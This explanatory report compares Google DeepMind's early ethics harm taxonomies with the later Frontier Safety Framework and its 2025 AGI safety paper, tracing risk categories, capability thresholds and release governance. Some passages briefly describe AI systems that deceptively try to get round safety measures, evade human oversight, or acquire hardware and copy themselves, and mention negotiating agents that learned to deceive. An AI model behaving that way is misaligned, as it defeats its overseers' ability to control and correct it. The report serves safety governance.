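# How Google DeepMind's early harm categories relate to its Frontier Safety Framework and its 2025 AGI safety approach

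## The documents compared and who wrote them

Google DeepMind is Google's main artificial intelligence (AI) laboratory and develops the Gemini models. Its researchers have published several accounts that classify the harm AI systems could do in different ways. Between 2021 and 2024, the laboratory's ethics researchers used broad social categories such as discrimination, misinformation and environmental damage. The Frontier Safety Framework, a set of company rules dating from May 2024, focuses on dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone prepare a biological weapon. A long paper on AGI safety from April 2025 classifies harm by cause: a person may intend it, the AI system may knowingly cause it, or it may happen without anyone intending it.

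The schemes overlap only partly. Help with cyberattacks appears in all of them, while unfair treatment of social groups is prominent in 2021 but has no threshold in the Framework. The question is which early concerns became conditions that a model must meet before release, which changed their meaning, and which stayed with ethics research and ordinary product policy. Google DeepMind does not appear to have published a mapping from the early categories to the later ones, so any mapping is an outside interpretation, and some of the placements are open to dispute.

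*Language modelling at scale* (Rae, Irving and Weidinger, 2021), a post on DeepMind's website, defines a language model as a system that predicts and generates text. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability its developer has reached. The glossary in Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) compares a frontier model's capabilities only with those of other Google models. *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as AI at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks.

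A taxonomy here is an ordered list of the ways a technology may hurt people or society. A sociotechnical approach covers both an AI system and the people and institutions around it, because both determine whether harm occurs. For example, a chatbot's wrong answer about a drug dose causes harm only if someone acts on it, which depends on how the product presents the answer, how much the user trusts it, and whether a pharmacist checks the dose first.

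### Ethics research, 2021 to 2024

On 8 December 2021 the laboratory, then named DeepMind, released three papers on language models. One reported on Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training). Another proposed a design that looks up passages in a large text collection, which reduces the energy needed for training. In the third, *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2021) presented the harm taxonomy, which describes 21 risks in six areas. They wanted to inform the decisions of organisations that build language models, contribute to public discussion, and guide research groups working on mitigations.

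Their sources included work in AI ethics, AI safety, linguistics, and race and gender studies, along with news reports and analyses by civil society organisations. For each risk, they noted whether it had been observed or was only anticipated. One reason for such breadth, according to Rae and colleagues, is that focusing too narrowly on one risk can make other problems worse. The taxonomy gives the example of toxic speech, where measures to reduce it can make a model work less well for some social groups.

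Weidinger and colleagues wrote between autumn 2020 and summer 2021, before chatbots were a mass product, and called the result "merely a starting point". They left out harms from training, such as the working conditions of people who label data, and risks specific to models that combine language with vision or robotics. They also deliberately excluded risks that depend on capabilities several years away or that would require superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. For some of these, they pointed readers to the literature on existential risk and AI safety. The 2021 list therefore contains little precedent for loss of human control, which was later added to the Framework.

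A shorter version, *Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models*, appeared in June 2022 at FAccT, an academic conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing. In October 2023, Weidinger and a partly different group moved from listing harms to measuring them in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*. They argued that testing a model on its own is not enough, and that evaluators should also study people using the model and its effects on society.

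The last of these ethics publications is *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, a book-length report from April 2024. Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, led the work with more than fifty co-authors. They tried to work out how future assistants that plan and act on a user's behalf should treat the user, the developer and anyone else their actions affect.

### The Framework and the AGI safety paper

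Version 1.0 of the Framework appeared on 17 May 2024, about a month after the report on assistants. According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, Google DeepMind was the third frontier AI company to adopt such a document. The Framework is meant to help the company notice when a model is approaching a capability that could lead to severe harm, and have protections ready by then. Google calls these capability thresholds Critical Capability Levels.

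The areas that the thresholds cover have changed between versions. The first set covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine learning R&D (the use of AI to develop more AI), according to *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* in AGORA, an archive of AI governance documents. Version 2.0, dated 4 February 2025, covered deceptive alignment as well as misuse, according to AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0*. In deceptive alignment, an AI system is aware that its goals conflict with human instructions and deliberately tries to get round the safety measures. Dragan and colleagues mention that two nonprofit research organisations, Apollo and Redwood Research, advised on the deceptive alignment section.

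By version 3.0 (22 September 2025), the list also included harmful manipulation. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists four domains: harmful manipulation, cybersecurity, machine learning R&D, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. It includes misalignment as an exploratory addition. Version 3.1 (17 April 2026) merged misalignment with machine learning R&D and introduced Tracked Capability Levels, which are lower thresholds for harm that is significant but not severe.

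Version 3.1 was still in use in the autumn of 2026. It was at the top of the list of versions on Google DeepMind's website in July. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash*, a September 2026 model card (a short public document about a model and its testing), refers to the April 2026 text as the latest. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), from October, contains assessments against the tracked levels as well as the critical ones. A trade press article by Rijo (2026), *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*, reported tighter security for three kinds of capability on 23 September. The change in its headline matches one that Google had recorded for version 3.1 in April, so the article need not indicate a newer revision.

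Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) published *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* in April 2025, between versions 2.0 and 3.0 of the Frontier Safety Framework. They set out technical ways to prevent "severe harm", by which they mean incidents consequential enough to significantly harm humanity. They had in mind AI systems that match or exceed the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, and they found it plausible that developers would build powerful AI systems by 2030. They name four areas of risk (misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks) and concentrate on misuse and misalignment. They group risks by remedy, because defending against a malicious person takes different measures from defending against an AI system that knowingly works against its developer.

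Shah and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that other risks matter too, and explain that severe risks need separate treatment because nobody can wait for them to happen before deciding what to do. Their 2025 paper therefore leaves out less severe risks, while the 2021 paper leaves out distant ones. These scope decisions explain some of the mismatch between the schemes, so a concern's absence from one scheme is weak evidence that its authors thought the concern unimportant.

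### Research papers and release rules

Of the nine publications, only the four versions of the Framework govern what Google may release.

| Date | Document | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| December 2021 | Harm taxonomy, by Weidinger and colleagues | Research |
| June 2022 | Conference version of the taxonomy | Research |
| October 2023 | Paper on sociotechnical evaluation | Research |
| April 2024 | Report on advanced AI assistants | Research |
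| May 2024 | Frontier Safety Framework 1.0 | Company policy |
| February 2025 | Frontier Safety Framework 2.0 | Company policy |
| April 2025 | AGI safety paper, by Shah and colleagues | Research |
| September 2025 | Frontier Safety Framework 3.0 | Company policy |
| April 2026 | Frontier Safety Framework 3.1 | Company policy |

The research papers are not binding. Rae and colleagues hoped that the 2021 papers would influence how DeepMind evaluates and deploys its models, but a taxonomy only describes risks and suggests ways to reduce them, so a laboratory can agree with all of it and still release a model. Under version 3.1 of the Framework, by contrast, Google assesses a new frontier model before its first release outside the company, with a possible exception for low-risk releases such as those to a small number of trusted testers. If the model has reached a threshold, Google releases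 it only after an internal governance body has judged the remaining risk acceptable.

Google found that Gemini 3.7 Flash had reached no threshold, and that its successor, 3.8 Flash, had no meaningful new capabilities that would change that finding. The company was less sure about the stronger Gemini 4 Argon. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, the blogger thezvi quotes Google's statement that it could not rule out that the model, without mitigations, was approaching critical levels for cyberattacks and biological risks, and the tracked level for evading human oversight. Google added mitigations in response.

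The AGI safety paper is research rather than company policy, and Shah and colleagues call their approach exploratory. They put their strategy against misuse into practice through the Framework, however, and Google cites the paper in version 3.1 for its safeguards against both misuse and misalignment. This ties the paper much more closely to company policy than the four ethics publications, none of which version 3.1 cites. That version lists "internal risk taxonomies" among the sources Google consults when it identifies risks, but it doesn't name any, so the early categories may have had some influence that the citations don't show.

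Calling the Framework "binding" also needs qualification, because Google writes it, judges its own compliance and reserves the right to change its approach. The outside analysis *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* finds that the new governance section lacks detail and that the whole arrangement depends on internal judgment, with limited external accountability. That seems fair. Version 3.1, for example, refers to "the appropriate governance function" without saying which body that is.

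Google says that its wider responsibility practices deal with risks outside the Framework's scope, and some of these practices set their own release conditions. Gemini 3.8 Flash, for example, had to meet "required launch thresholds" for child safety, which is not a Framework domain. Google (2026) describes testing its models against content policies as well as frameworks, and adding safety filters around the models. An early concern with no Critical Capability Level may therefore still delay a release, under rules that the company describes in less public detail.

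### The people

DeepMind began as an independent company in London in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. In April 2023, Google merged it with Google Brain, the AI group inside Google Research, to form Google DeepMind. The taxonomy and its conference version therefore come from DeepMind before the merger, while the 2023 evaluation paper and all later documents come from Google DeepMind. Co-founder Demis Hassabis led the laboratory until August 2026, when Koray Kavukcuoglu took over (Mathur, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*).

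"Ethics programme" is shorthand for the research on social harms outside the Framework; no single department has that name. Laura Weidinger and Iason Gabriel are its most visible authors. The AGI safety researchers work on making advanced systems follow human intentions and on containing those that do not. Rohin Shah is the lead author of their 2025 paper, and Anca Dragan is the last author. Both areas of research also had links to the company's oversight bodies in 2025. Shane Legg, who co-founded the company and co-wrote the AGI safety paper, led an AGI Safety Council that recommended safety measures. It worked closely with the Responsibility and Safety Council, which reviewed projects against Google's AI Principles. Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, co-chaired the Responsibility and Safety Council with Helen King, then senior director of responsibility.

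Only Zachary Kenton signed both the 2021 taxonomy, which has 23 authors, and the AGI safety paper, which has 30. The two groups had more contact than this overlap suggests. Earlier in 2021, Kenton was the lead author of *Alignment of Language Agents*, a paper on how language models might fail to do what their designers want. His co-authors included Weidinger, Gabriel and Geoffrey Irving, who all went on to sign the taxonomy, and Tom Everitt and Vladimir Mikulik, who later signed the AGI safety paper. The taxonomy refers readers to *Alignment of Language Agents*, among other works, for the long-term risks that it leaves out. People from both groups worked together again on the 2024 report on assistants, whose contributors included Kenton and three others who signed the AGI safety paper, Victoria Krakovna, Allan Dafoe and Sébastien Krier.

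The Framework lists no authors, but Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) signed the post announcing version 3.0. Flynn and Dragan also co-wrote the AGI safety paper, while none of the three co-wrote the 2021 taxonomy. Judging by these names, the Framework had closer ties to the safety researchers than to the ethicists, with King representing the responsibility side.

At the end of August 2026 the press reported that Google was moving its AI responsibility team of roughly 90 people out of Google DeepMind and into its global affairs organisation, which handles lobbying and public policy. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reports that some staff feared the move would reduce independence and make it harder to spot risks in new models. King, who leads the team, gave assurances that its work, staffing and access to DeepMind would not change and that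 it would keep publishing research, according to Darth Sahara's *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind* (2026), which draws on an account in Quartz. The team evaluates models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, which the Framework covers. It also studies how people use chatbots and how chatbots affect them psychologically, which is much closer to the concerns of 2021.

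## The harm categories of 2021 to 2024

Between December 2021 and April 2024, DeepMind's ethics researchers classified the harms of AI four times. Harms moved between headings from one list to the next, and a few were dropped or added late. The result of tracing a concern from this work to the Framework therefore depends on which list one starts from.

### The 2021 taxonomy

Weidinger and colleagues described the mechanism that produces the harm in each of the taxonomy's six areas. They labelled a risk "observed" if it was already well documented, and "anticipated" if it needed further study to establish how likely it was and in what circumstances. Of the 21 risks, eleven are labelled "observed" and ten "anticipated".

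| Area | How the harm arises | Observed risks | Anticipated risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination, exclusion and toxicity | The model accurately reflects unjust or toxic language in its training text | Stereotypes and unfair discrimination; exclusionary norms; toxic language; lower performance for some languages and social groups | None |
| Information hazards | The model outputs private or safety-critical information that its training text contains or implies | Leaking private information | Correctly inferring private information; leaking or correctly inferring other sensitive information |
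| Misinformation harms | The model assigns high probability to false, misleading or poor information | Spreading false or misleading information; material harm from bad information, for example in medicine or law; leading users to unethical or illegal acts | None |
| Malicious uses | People intentionally use the model to cause harm | None | Cheaper and more effective disinformation; fraud, scams and targeted manipulation; code for cyberattacks, weapons or other malicious use; illegitimate surveillance and censorship |
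| Human-computer interaction harms | An application engages the user in conversation | Promoting stereotypes through an assistant's apparent gender or ethnicity | Overreliance or unsafe use because the system seems human; exploiting user trust, nudging or manipulation |
| Automation, access and environmental harms | Widely used applications benefit some groups more than others | Environmental harm from operating models; unequal access to benefits | Greater inequality and worse jobs; undermining creative economies |

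An exclusionary norm is an assumption that leaves some people out. For example, a model that defines a family as a married man and woman with children leaves out single parents.

Discrimination, information hazards and misinformation all have roots in the way language models learn. Weidinger, Uesato and colleagues (2022), in *Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models*, the conference version of the taxonomy, write the probability that a model assigns to a text as a product:

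p(w₁, …, w_T) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(w_T | w₁, …, w_{T−1})

Here w₁ to w_T are the words of the text in order, and each factor is the probability of a word given all the words before it. Training adjusts the model's parameters to make this product large for the training texts. The formula has no term that rewards fairness, privacy or truth.

A model can therefore do well at its training task and still cause harm. In one test that Weidinger and colleagues cite, GPT-3, a 2020 model from OpenAI, linked "Muslim" to "terrorist" in 23% of cases. A chatbot called Lee Luda disclosed names, addresses and bank account numbers from its training data. Falsehoods are harder to remove, because a model can produce them even when it learns only from true sentences. A model trained on "Leila owns a car" and "Max owns a cat" may assign a fairly high probability to "Leila owns a cat", whether or not Leila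 has one. Weidinger and colleagues concluded that making models larger would not fully solve this problem. They also thought that a model right 99% of the time might be more dangerous than one right half the time, because people would come to rely on it.

The six areas are sorted by different principles. Discrimination, information hazards and misinformation are mostly kinds of harmful content. Malicious uses depend on what the user intends, interaction harms depend on the product being conversational, and the last area depends on how widely society uses the technology. The same harm can therefore fall under more than one area. A false news story is misinformation if the model produces it by accident, but a malicious use if someone requested it to mislead people. Leaking private details from the training data is an information hazard, while coaxing them out of a chatbot's user is an interaction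 harm. Manipulation appears in three areas: a model might infer which politicians would accept a bribe, help a scammer imitate a relative, or nudge its own user.

This overlap is a minor problem in a survey of risks, because similar harms can need different remedies. Weidinger and colleagues make this point about privacy. A leak happens because the model has stored some of its training data, and developers can reduce the risk with differential privacy, a technique that limits how much anyone can learn about one individual. A correct guess about somebody's religion or sexual orientation needs no stored record of that person, so the remedy may be to stop the model from making such guesses in a particular application.

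The overlap makes it harder to compare the taxonomy with later schemes. Its malicious uses area closely resembles what the AGI safety paper calls misuse, but no other area corresponds as a whole to a Framework domain or to one of that paper's four causes of harm, so the schemes have to be compared risk by risk.

The labels describe how strong the evidence was in 2021, not how severe the harm would be, and Weidinger and colleagues applied them somewhat unevenly. They labelled disinformation "anticipated", yet they reported that a student's blog post, written with GPT-3 and hardly edited, had reached the top of Hacker News, and that few readers noticed a model had written it. They labelled the stereotyping of assistants "observed" based on studies of voice assistants, although most voice assistants did not use language models at the time. All four malicious uses carry the label "anticipated",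 so it should not be taken to mean "less important".

The entry on code for cyberattacks and weapons is also narrower than it sounds, because Weidinger and colleagues meant malware and code for technologies such as autonomous weapon systems. None of the 21 entries is about biological or chemical weapons, which the Framework now covers.

### The exclusions, and what "added" can mean

Besides distant capabilities and superintelligence, Weidinger and colleagues left out harms from training, including harms in the supply chains for computer hardware and most of the environmental harm from building a model. They also did not weigh risks against benefits, and they left out risks that depend on a specific application. In the conference version, they give a psychotherapy chatbot as an example of such an application and make an exception only for general conversational agents.

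These exclusions matter for any claim that DeepMind later "added" a concern, because a concern can be missing from the 2021 list for different reasons. Loss of human control is missing because it was ruled out of scope. When version 2.0 of the Framework took up deceptive alignment in 2025, the topic was new to the company's release rules but not to its researchers. Manipulation was on the list from the start, and version 3.0 changed its status from a described risk to a threshold. Biological weapons are a less certain case. The exclusion of capabilities several years away may have covered them, but the 2021 paper does not say so. Compared with the taxonomy, at least, they do look like a real addition.

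The early harm categories were not fully separate from distant risks either. Weidinger and colleagues warned in 2021 that people who blindly trust a human-like agent may give up effective control over decisions. They also cited a 2017 experiment in which two AI agents negotiating in ordinary language learned to deceive, although nobody had designed them to. They used the experiment as evidence that a chatbot might learn to nudge its users, but it could just as easily illustrate a paper on misalignment.

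### The conference version of 2022

In the conference version, Weidinger and colleagues say they held workshops at DeepMind to look for emerging problems, then checked for gaps with a literature review. The list of risks stayed much the same. They still counted 21, although the text has headings for only 20, partly because they merged some entries on privacy and misinformation.

A few smaller edits are relevant to the later history. Disinformation moved from "anticipated" to "observed", while unequal access to benefits moved the other way. The heading on malicious code lost the word "weapons" and now referred only to cybersecurity threats. Nudging, deception and manipulation became a separate risk. The corresponding entry in the 2021 overview table was about winning a user's trust to obtain private information. The 2022 entry describes a conversational agent that learns to exploit human cognitive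 biases to achieve a larger objective, which is much closer to what the Framework now calls harmful manipulation.

Weidinger and colleagues also asked when a model is "safe enough". They argued that measurements are not much use without a threshold to compare them with, that high-stakes uses need stricter thresholds, and that it matters who sets them. They thought that in some fields developers might be unable to give the necessary assurance, which would limit how the model could be used. They did not propose any thresholds, but the Framework later did, for a much shorter list of risks.

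### The revised areas of 2023

*Assessing Language Model Deployment with Risk Cards* (2023), a paper from outside DeepMind, argues that the taxonomy and others like it are valuable for mapping harms but too general for assessing how risky a particular product is. False information, for example, may be a high risk when a user asks about politics and a low one when the user is writing fiction.

In *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023), Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues combined several published taxonomies, including their own, into a list of harms against which to check existing tests. They did not present the list as a new contribution. It again has six areas and 21 risks, and it covers systems that generate images, audio and video as well as text.

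| Area in 2023 | Risks | Main change from 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Representation and toxicity | Unfair representation; worse performance for some groups; toxic content | Exclusionary norms lose their separate entry |
| Misinformation | False beliefs; erosion of trust in public information; pollution of the information ecosystem | Effects on society get their own entries |
| Information and safety | Privacy infringement; spread of dangerous information | Instructions for a new biological hazard serve as the example of dangerous information |
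| Malicious use | Influence operations; fraud; defamation; security threats | Defamation comes in; surveillance and censorship drop out |
| Human autonomy and integrity | Use of a person's likeness without consent; persuasion and manipulation; overreliance; misappropriation of content or data | Replaces human-computer interaction harms |
| Socioeconomic and environmental | Unequal access; environmental damage; inequality and precarious work; undermining creative economies; exploitative data sourcing | Harms from building models come in |

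The list now included two harms that the 2021 list had excluded: exploitative labour in building AI systems, and environmental damage from developing models, not only from running them. It also included several kinds of harm that depend on images or sound, such as deepfakes (realistic synthetic images or recordings of real people).

The definition of "security threats" also brought back weapons, mentioning their development alongside cyberattacks. The example of a biological hazard comes from OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 documentation. The ethics researchers had therefore named biological risk in print seven months before the first version of the Framework. They marked both the biological hazard and the hacking of government systems as hypothetical, but their examples of fraud, influence operations and manipulation were real cases of harms that had been only "anticipated" in 2021.

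"Human Autonomy and Integrity Harms" is the area whose name and definition come closest to the Framework's concern with loss of control. Weidinger and colleagues define it as AI systems "compromising human agency, or circumventing meaningful human control". The four risks listed under it concern people who lose control over their own decisions, likeness or work: a person whose face appears in a fake video, a user whom an assistant talks into self-harm, a student whose critical thinking declines through overuse of AI, and an artist whose work a company uses for training without consent. The second half of the definition could also cover an AI system that escapes its developer's oversight, but none of the four risks involves such a system.

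They wanted their approach to serve researchers working on ethical harms as well as those working on AI safety. The two fields had developed separately, they wrote, partly because the two groups disagreed about how soon the harms would arrive, but advances in generative AI were now bringing them together. They suggested treating each risk area as lasting while its form changes with the technology. Bias, for instance, was a known problem in older language software and became more complex in generative systems. On this view, a laboratory would need only one set of risk areas for present and future harms. The Framework instead covered a short list of severe risks.

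### Three layers of evaluation

In the 2023 paper, Weidinger and colleagues also proposed evaluation at three layers. Capability evaluation tests the AI system and its technical parts. Human interaction evaluation studies people using the system. Systemic impact evaluation looks at effects on society, the economy and the natural environment. They drew on safety engineering to argue for looking beyond the model, because harm can come from the many interactions between software and people.

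Their worked example is misinformation. At the capability layer, evaluators can measure how often a system produces false statements. The TruthfulQA questions, for example, test whether a model repeats falsehoods it learned from human writing. A high error rate is a warning sign, but it imperfectly measures the potential to mislead, because some false output, such as a generated video of a cat scuba diving, will fool almost nobody. Evaluators can also measure how realistic the output looks, or ask experts whether its subject is politically sensitive, as footage of a protest just before an election would be.

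Human interaction evaluation can show whether the output deceives anyone. Researchers typically ask participants to tell synthetic content from human-made content, or compare participants' political opinions before and after they read AI-written text. Such studies can also reveal side effects of remedies such as warning labels. Earlier research had found that labelling some items as fake can make unlabelled items seem more accurate, and Weidinger and colleagues wanted researchers to check whether labels on AI-generated content do the same.

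Some effects are visible only across a whole population. To find out whether AI systems erode trust in the news, researchers can track public trust through surveys or measure how much false synthetic content is in circulation. One cited study compared activity on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, between places with different levels of access to an AI system. This kind of evidence arrives late, since the system must already be in wide use. Forecasts and trial releases can give earlier but less reliable indications.

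Weidinger and colleagues also sketched how the scheme would apply to dangerous information, a topic much closer to what the Framework covers. A capability test would show whether the model can output harmful biological information. A user study would measure how likely people are to follow dangerous instructions by accident, for instance when using the system as a laboratory assistant, and how much difficulty someone with bad intentions would face. At the systemic layer, researchers would model how a new biological hazard might spread.

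Evaluators can work on all three layers at once, but responsibility for them differs. Model developers are best placed to test capabilities, product developers to study users, and governments and other outside bodies to assess effects on society. Google develops both the Gemini models and the products built on them, so by this reasoning it has the main responsibility for two of the three layers.

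### The survey of existing tests

To see how much of this testing was already being done, Weidinger and colleagues collected every relevant evaluation known to the co-authors and reviewers up to 10 October 2023. They included an academic paper or online report if it contained an evaluation that someone had applied to a generative AI system. They then sorted the evaluations by harm area, type of output and layer.

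Three quarters of the evaluations tested text output, only four tested audio, and none tested video. Most evaluations were at the capability layer, and few covered human interaction or systemic impact. Coverage was especially sparse for three categories of harm: information and safety, human autonomy and integrity, and socioeconomic and environmental.

Representation harms were relatively well covered, but their evaluations still had large gaps. The review found 83 evaluations, but 60 of these covered text only, and 17% dealt with binary gender and occupation, for example by checking whether a model assumes that a nurse is a woman. Several tests of discrimination looked only at gender or skin colour and ignored disability, age, religion, nationality and social class. The review attributes part of this pattern to researchers reusing two tests, Winogender and WinoBias, as general measures of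 bias, although they were designed for the narrow problem of working out whom a pronoun refers to. Developers of image tests also copied the focus on gender and occupation.

The survey relied on what one group of people knew, missed any tests that companies had not published, and counted tests without measuring their quality. The paper acknowledges that it may be incomplete, but the differences it found are so large that a few missed papers would hardly change the main result. The survey suggests that some early concerns did not become thresholds in the Framework partly because there were few established ways to measure them in 2023. That can't be the whole explanation, since tests for dangerous information were also scarce, yet the Framework covers biological risk.

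Weidinger and colleagues also argued that evaluation results should reach decision-makers in time to influence their decisions, and that companies need to be able to respond by delaying or stopping a release, or by suspending a system already in use. They wanted this for social harms as much as for severe ones. They added that a system's developers should not see the tests used for final assurance, because a test stops being a good measure once developers optimize for it.

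### The 2024 report on assistants

In *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues turned from AI models in general to one type of product, the assistant that carries out sequences of actions for its user. Such assistants had only begun to appear in late 2023, so the researchers had to reason about technology that did not fully exist. They used present evidence to model likely futures and then judged those futures ethically, a method they called "sociotechnical speculative ethics".

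This reversed a choice made in 2021, when the taxonomy excluded capabilities that were several years away. Gabriel and colleagues argued that anyone who waits for certainty will probably be too late to intervene. A year later, Shah and colleagues gave a similar reason for treating severe risks separately.

After chapters on the technology, the report moves outward from the assistant to society. One part covers value alignment, well-being, safety and malicious uses. The next covers the relationship between assistant and user, with chapters on influence, anthropomorphism (here, giving a machine human-like features), appropriate relationships, trust and privacy. The last main part covers cooperation, access and opportunity, misinformation, the economy, the environment and evaluation. Most of the 2021 harms are still recognisable here. Discrimination, which came first on the 2021 list, has no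 chapter of its own, and the nearest equivalent is the chapter on access.

Value alignment was the largest addition. It is the problem of making an AI system act according to the right goals or values, and the system's behaviour depends heavily on whose values those are. Gabriel and colleagues describe alignment as a relationship between four parties: the assistant, the user, the developer and society. An assistant can fail any of the three human parties. For example, it can serve the user at society's expense by helping them defraud a stranger, or serve the developer at the user's expense by steering the user towards products that earn the developer money.

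As the second example shows, Gabriel and colleagues consider an assistant misaligned if it exploits its users exactly as its developer wishes. Shah and colleagues do not, because their AGI safety paper reserves the term for systems that knowingly work against their developer. The two documents overlap somewhat in subject, but the 2024 report treats the developer as one of the parties whose interests may need to be kept in check. Its chapter on safety is closer to the later paper, and attributes dangerous behaviour either to failures of capability or to failures related to the system's goals.

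The chapter on influence expands on a single entry in the taxonomy. It distinguishes persuasion, manipulation, deception, coercion and exploitation, and discusses when each might be permissible, so it does not treat influence itself as a harm. A later chapter covers longer-term relationships, in which an assistant might hurt its user emotionally or physically, limit the user's personal development, exploit emotional dependence, or make the user dependent in practical ways. Some of these harms can occur without deception, and they may build up slowly over many conversations.

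On misinformation, Gabriel and colleagues worried more about the effects of a trusted assistant than about isolated false answers. People may stop checking what it tells them. An assistant that tries to match its user's expectations may reinforce the user's political views. Large volumes of plausible but poor information could weaken trust in shared knowledge, and malicious users could aim disinformation at very specific targets.

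The chapter on cooperation describes a kind of harm with no counterpart among the 21 risks of 2021. Assistants that each serve their own user faithfully may still produce a bad result together. Suppose every assistant books tables at several restaurants in case its user's plans change. Each user gains some flexibility, but restaurants appear full while many tables stay empty. Everyone would be better off if no assistant made extra bookings, yet any one of them can still benefit its user by making them. Economists call this a collective action problem. Making each assistant more obedient to its user would not solve it, and might make it worse. Shah and colleagues later classed harms of this type, in which no single party is at fault, as structural risks.

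## How the Frontier Safety Framework decides what counts as a severe risk

The Framework's Critical Capability Levels (CCLs) are the kind of thresholds that the ethics researchers called for in 2022. Google sets them by starting with a severe harm and identifying the capabilities a model would need to cause it, so even a common, well-documented harm can have no CCL.

### From a path to harm to a threshold

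Google first identifies the main foreseeable paths by which a model could lead to severe harm. It then defines the CCL as the smallest set of capabilities a model would need to follow such a path. According to a footnote in Google DeepMind's *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), the model only has to be capable enough "to play a role in causing such harm".

The two biological Critical Capability Levels (CCLs) in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024) show how this works. Non-experts can't carry out many known biological threats because they don't know how harmful particular agents are or how to obtain and use them. A model could therefore enable a deadly attack by giving an amateur this knowledge, for example through detailed instructions. One of the CCLs described a model with that capability.

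Most of the 2024 thresholds described what a model could do. Since version 3.0, the three CCLs for misuse have also required that the result be "additional expected harm at severe scale". "Additional" means compared with a world without generative AI. "Expected" harm usually means harm weighted by its probability, so a small chance of a huge disaster can count as much as a larger chance of a smaller one. Google gives no formula for calculating it. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) explained in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* that they sharpened the definitions to identify the threats that need the strictest governance.

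Version 3.1 does not define "severe" in its glossary or specify a number of deaths or sum of money that would qualify. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025) was more concrete about weapons and referred to a "mass casualty event", a phrase that does not appear in later versions.

### The risk domains in each version

The table groups the domains by subject and gives the number of thresholds in each. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. A TCL, or Tracked Capability Level, is the lower kind of threshold.

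| Subject | 1.0 (May 2024) | 2.0 (February 2025) | 3.0 (September 2025) | 3.1 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Biosecurity: 2 CCLs | CBRN: 1 CCL | CBRN: 1 CCL | CBRN: 1 CCL, 1 TCL |
| Cyberattacks | Cybersecurity: 2 CCLs | Cyber: 2 CCLs | Cyber: 1 CCL | Cyber: 1 CCL |
| Manipulation | None | None | Harmful manipulation: 1 exploratory CCL | Harmful manipulation: 1 exploratory CCL |
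| AI that speeds up AI development | Machine learning R&D: 2 CCLs | Machine learning R&D: 2 CCLs | Machine learning R&D: 2 CCLs | Machine learning R&D and misalignment: 2 CCLs |
| AI that acquires resources and copies itself | Autonomy: 1 CCL | None | None | None |
| AI that undermines human control | None | Deceptive alignment: 2 CCLs | Misalignment: 2 illustrative CCLs | Machine learning R&D and misalignment: 1 TCL |

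Every version of the framework has seven thresholds, but their purpose has changed. In 2024, Google DeepMind described nearly every risk as misuse. This included autonomy, where a model that could rent hardware and run copies of itself on it was a danger "if misused". Version 2.0 added the possibility that the AI system itself is the adversary. Machine learning R&D remained under misuse until version 3.0 gave it its own section.

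Google DeepMind also listed possible additions in version 1.0, including misaligned AI and chemical, radiological and nuclear risks. It added both to the Framework nine months later. The company was already testing for the weapons risks, which must have made it easier to turn them into a formal domain. The examples did not include manipulation, although the ethics researchers had been writing about it since 2021.

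### From early warning to the release decision

Before the first external release of a new frontier model, Google carries out a "critical capability assessment", which consists mainly of early warning evaluations. These evaluations test the model in specific threat scenarios to find out how close it is to a threshold. Testers may give the model extra software tools and computing time, because testing it without them could underestimate what other people will be able to do with it. For later versions of the same model, Google first makes a simpler check of features such as size and benchmark scores, and repeats the full assessment only if the model has become capable enough to undermine the earlier conclusion.

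A model's capabilities can grow between assessments, so Google sets an alert threshold slightly below each CCL. In version 1.0, the company also aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute (a measure of training that also reflects better algorithms) and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning (further training of an existing model). Version 2.0 replaced these intervals with "regularly", and version 3.1 has "as appropriate".

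When a model crosses an alert threshold, Google analyses the risk, with outside experts if it sees a need, and draws up a response plan. Most plans consist mainly of mitigations, but if the model is still far from the CCL and the risk is acceptable, the plan may move the alert threshold instead. That is sensible when a test has turned out to be too easy, but it also lets the company cancel a warning it has just received. Version 3.0 suggested additional assessments in that situation.

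Security mitigations protect the model's weights (its learned parameters) from theft and tampering, since anyone who has the weights can remove the safeguards. Google takes its security levels from a scale developed by RAND, an American research institute, and recommends higher levels for automated AI research than for misuse. Deployment mitigations apply to the model in use and include training it to refuse dangerous requests, monitoring conversations, closing accounts and checking users' identities.

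Google then assesses the residual risk that remains after mitigation. For example, testers may try to get past the model's refusals. If the model has reached a CCL, the company must also write a safety case, which explains why the remaining risk is acceptable so that others can examine the argument. An internal governance body decides whether to release the model. For misuse, this review applies only to releases outside Google. For machine learning R&D and misalignment, it also applies to high-risk internal uses, such as automating AI research, because a model could do damage there without reaching the public.

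A model that has reached neither a CCL nor a TCL counts as acceptable without further argument. "Acceptable" refers only to the risks the Framework covers. Version 3.0 made this explicit with the phrase "acceptable level of severe risk".

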